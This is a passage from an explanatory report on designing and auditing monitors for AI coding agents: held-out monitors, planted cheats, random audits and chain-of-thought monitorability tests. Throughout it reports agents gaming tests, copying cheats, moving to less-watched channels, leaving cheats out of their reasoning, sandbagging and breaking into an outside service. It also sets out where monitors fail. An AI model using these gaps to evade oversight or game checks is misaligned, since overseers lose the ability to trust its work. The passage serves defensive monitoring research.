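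*Diversification* means adding measures, even ones that track the goal less closely. If schools are judged half on reading and half on arithmetic, they have a reason to drop science and art. Adding even a rough measure of those subjects reduces that pressure. But each new measure can be gamed in its own way, and several measures with the same weakness add little. For example, testing pupils in more subjects doesn't help if they cheat on tests.

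If the software company used three monitors that each catch 80% of cheats and make independent mistakes, together they would miss only 0.8% of cheats. If each flags 2% of honest work, the combined false-alarm rate is 5.9%, so the 9,000 honest submissions produce about 530 false alarms a month, compared with 180 from one monitor. If all three read the chain of thought, they will all miss a cheat that an agent never writes about there. Once one agent finds such a cheat, others can copy it, and the monitors' mistakes are no longer independent.

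*Specification after the fact* means choosing the measure after the work is finished. Agents can't tell one another about a measure nobody has chosen yet. The company could keep complete logs and search them each month with a new monitor, or search them for a trick an investigator has just discovered. The drawbacks are slow feedback and more discretion for whoever chooses the measure, who may use it to justify a decision already made. Manheim therefore suggests leaving only part of the measure open, such as the weights, and letting someone who is not directly involved choose that part.

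These strategies work partly by weakening the link between behaviour and reward, so they can also weaken the incentive to behave well. This is a serious drawback for a measure that has to motivate people, but it matters much less for a diagnostic, which only has to be informative.

### A design for the software team

The company could combine these ideas with the results of earlier experiments. The design below is a proposal, and the evidence for its parts varies:

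| Part | Rule for the software team | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Separate storage and access | The training code and the orchestrator cannot read alarms, and someone regularly checks a sample of what the graders receive | Accidental exposure at several AI companies, and Google's comparison of two training runs |
| Held-out monitor | A second monitor reads different evidence, and nobody uses it to block or retrain agents | Experiments in which hidden tests revealed cheating that the training monitor missed |
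| Limited consultations | The held-out monitor gives only a pass or a fail, a fixed number of times per model | Proofs and simulations for reused test sets, but no tests on monitors of agents |
| Coverage of all channels | The monitor samples code, reviews, messages and scratch files at similar rates | A toy game in which agents moved to the less monitored channel |
| Verdicts outside the shared record | Rejected code goes to investigators, and other agents cannot read it | Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied even rejected cheats |

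The held-out monitor must be structurally independent of both the reward and the working monitor. The hidden tests in the experiments were a good check because they measured whether a program worked, and agents could not change that by explaining themselves differently.

A company can monitor its agents' channels evenly even when monitoring everything would be too expensive. In Liu and Xia's game, agents switched channels because the monitor inspected the two at very different rates. If a company can read only 30% of its agents' communication, it should probably read 30% of each channel rather than 90% of one and almost none of another. A channel that is easier for agents to use or harder to interpret may need a higher rate.

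Coverage can also fail simply because a monitor isn't running. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) report OpenAI's claim that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face if it had been running at the time. They also note that outsiders testing monitoring systems by trying to defeat them have found gaps in coverage.

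Keeping verdicts out of the shared record also prevents honest agents from learning from them. In Vaid's experiments, messages that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced cheating. The company could therefore tell all its agents that a test is faulty and that they should report it, without showing them the code that exploited it or explaining how the monitor found that code.

The person who investigates alarms should not control the agents' reward or receive a bonus that depends on the alarm count.

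Some designs only partly separate the diagnostic from the reward. *Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system for running teams of agents in which AI judges approve or reject the work. Its "Goodhart detector" checks for four signs of gaming: unusual patterns of agreement among the judges, confidence that exceeds accuracy, scores that rise too quickly, and teams that converge on the same few arrangements. If the risk seems high, the system discards the evaluation and repeats it with new judges.

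Monitoring the judges is sensible, but the detector's findings feed into the judges' assessment. Rejected teams get redesigned, and the system records a reward to improve its later choices. If the detector affects those choices, it is part of what the system optimises.

Bhardwaj does not report testing whether the detector catches gaming. One of the detector's rules also looks mistaken. It treats low entropy as a sign that judges disagree, but the entropy of a set of votes is zero when everyone agrees and rises as they disagree. A trial of the broader self-improvement loop found no significant improvement, and average scores fell from 0.564 to 0.519. Bhardwaj attributes this to a simplified simulation and treats the finding as a negative preliminary result.

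### Planting cheats and auditing at random

Even a well-designed monitor can become less sensitive as agents change, so the company needs to keep measuring its sensitivity. It can plant known cheats among the submissions and count how many the monitor catches. If the monitor catches 30 of 50, its estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. Narrowing that to about 5 percentage points either way would take around 370 planted cheats, but 50 are enough to show that the monitor no longer catches 90%.

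The company can use this estimate to correct the alarm rate. At 3.76%, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gave a misconduct rate of 2% when the manager assumed the original sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 60%, the rate is

(0.0376 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 3.0%.

The estimate ranges from 2.5% to 4.0% across the interval for sensitivity, without accounting for errors in the other two figures. The company should also check the false-alarm rate by running the monitor on submissions that investigators have confirmed to be honest.

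These estimates depend on how closely the planted cheats resemble real ones. The staff will plant tricks they already know about, and the monitor may catch those more often than new ones. If a fifth of real cheats use a trick that nobody has thought of, and the monitor misses all of them, a sensitivity of 60% on planted cheats means 48% on real ones. The company can reduce this problem by including cheats that audits have uncovered, or by training separate agents to cheat and planting what they produce. Manheim also recommends asking people, before a measure comes into use, to imagine how it could fail, but warns that such exercises are often done badly.

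The company must keep the planted cheats away from the other agents, which might copy them. After using them to improve the monitor, it also needs new ones, because the old ones become an unreliable test, like a reused holdout set.

With random audits, the company doesn't have to guess what cheats look like. It chooses submissions at random, whether or not the monitor has flagged them, and investigates each one thoroughly. The share that turn out to be cheats is a direct estimate of the misconduct rate. But cheats may be rare enough for the audits to miss. If agents cheat in 4% of submissions, 50 audits will find no cheats about 13% of the time (0.96^50 ≈ 0.13), and the company would need 74 audits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 50 audits find nothing, the misconduct rate could still be nearly 6%.

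The manager can find out whether misconduct or the monitor's sensitivity fell by auditing as few as 50 submissions, chosen at random from those that raised no alarm. When the alarm rate fell from 10.8% to 3.76%, 9,624 submissions went unflagged. If misconduct had fallen, 20 of these were cheats, and 50 audits would find none of them 90% of the time. If sensitivity had fallen, 804 were cheats, and 50 audits would find none only about 1% of the time.

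This calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every cheat they examine. If they recognise only 70%, the chance of finding none of the 804 rises to about 5%, which is still low. It is a more serious problem if the auditors rely on the same evidence as the monitor, because both would then miss a cheat that leaves no trace in the chain of thought. Auditors should be able to run new tests on the code and compare agents' logs with records that the agents cannot edit.

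Planted cheats and audits work well together. Planted cheats easily provide many positive cases but may be unrealistic, while audits examine real behaviour but find few cheats for the effort. If the two methods give very different estimates of the misconduct rate, agents are probably cheating in ways that the company hasn't planted.

### Measuring monitorability

Developers also use standard tests to compare how easy different models are to monitor. The best-known set comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of it for others to use, leaving out tests that rely on private or restricted data. The tests are of three types:

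- *Intervention* tests change something in the task, such as adding a hint that points to one answer. The monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the model.
- *Process* tests ask whether the reasoning reveals the steps that the model used, such as which theorems it applied to a mathematics problem.
- *Outcome-property* tests ask whether the reasoning reveals something about the result. For example, if a program passes the tests for an impossible coding task, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to notice.

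The monitorability score multiplies a monitor's sensitivity, the share of cases it should flag that it does flag, by the share of other cases it leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero, and one that guesses by coin toss scores about 0.25. Unlike an alarm rate, the score does not improve just because the monitor becomes less sensitive. But calculating it requires cases in which the researchers know the right answer, so the tests use constructed tasks.

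Guan and colleagues measure monitorability instead of *faithfulness*, which is how closely the written reasoning matches the model's actual computation. Monitoring doesn't require complete faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication may leave out that two times two is four, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the rest.

The tests can score a monitor incorrectly. In an intervention test, OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and takes the difference as the size of the effect. It originally kept every problem with a positive difference. But when the change has no effect, the difference is still positive about half the time by chance, and including those problems lowers the monitor's score for failing to detect an influence that didn't exist.

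This produced a misleading result in a test of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers. The monitorability score appeared to drop late in a frontier model's training because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging and the score was measuring ordinary mistakes. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem shows a clear effect, and the other 40% to calculate the score. With this correction, so few problems qualified after about 600 training steps that Guan and colleagues would no longer report a score there.

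Using separate runs matters because selecting problems with large measured effects also favors those whose effects looked large by chance, as in regressional Goodhart. The second set of runs did not influence the selection, so it gives a fair estimate of the effect.

The score can also depend on features that have little to do with honesty. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compared two related models and found similar monitorability, although DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought. Longer chains are generally easier to monitor, so the difference in length may have hidden another difference between the models. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applied six of OpenAI's tests to 12 models and found that the relationship between monitorability and a model's control over its reasoning varied with the test and the kind of control. An average over the tests could hide this variation.

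A test may also give too much reassurance about difficult tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows that monitoring can fail on tasks for which models need their written reasoning. The method tests whether a monitor can identify the key factors behind an answer, such as which of a patient's features led to a diagnosis of thyroid disease. A model may need written reasoning to reach its answer but still leave out the factor that matters.

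### Could developers optimise the monitorability score?

Developers already have reasons to want a high monitorability score. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using these scores to guide decisions about algorithms, data and architecture, such as rejecting a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. Using the score only to reject changes that lower it substantially would put little optimization pressure on it, but comparing dozens of designs and keeping the highest scorer would put much more, even if no model ever received the score as a reward.

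A developer could raise the score in ways that improve monitoring in general or in ways that help mainly on the tests. It could encourage longer reasoning, for example, or train a model on similar tasks until it reliably mentioned hints. Most of the tests are now public, so they could also end up in training data by accident. The tests OpenAI kept private could reveal such effects, but only if OpenAI limits how often it uses them to choose between models.

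Public reporting adds another incentive. OpenAI has promised to publish the scores of its future frontier reasoning models for as long as chain-of-thought monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish more, partly because a decline in monitorability would then damage the developers' reputations.

So far, developers do not appear to have successfully optimised the scores they report. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra scored lower than earlier models. According to Davies and Bearman, this disclosure attracted considerable scrutiny, but OpenAI released the model anyway, and they conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability. The case also shows that a developer will sometimes report a bad score, though this could change if regulators or customers began to require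 good ones.

Davies and Bearman propose that developers report on five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw chain of thought and check relevant details of the model's architecture;
- how easily a person can follow the reasoning;
- how well it reflects the model's computation;
- how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor;
- how much the monitor gains from reading the reasoning as well as the actions.

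They found that each of the five items has appeared in at least one developer's reports, but that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five. They also ask developers to explain important differences between the monitor they tested and the one they use. A powerful monitor's high score in a laboratory is little evidence that a cheaper one that reads only some of the agents' work will perform well.

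They deliberately do not prescribe particular tests, partly to make gaming harder. This is a form of Manheim's trade-off between resisting manipulation and being easy to understand. Developers who choose their own tests can choose flattering ones, and outsiders will find the results hard to compare. Using the same public tests for everyone makes the results comparable but easier to optimise.

Outside evaluators could avoid part of this trade-off by giving every developer the same unpublished tests. Davies and Bearman recommend that evaluators inside the companies, or an independent verification organisation, repeat their review with deeper access. Participating developers have already given METR this kind of access in a pilot assessment, sharing internal models and their raw chains of thought under agreed terms.
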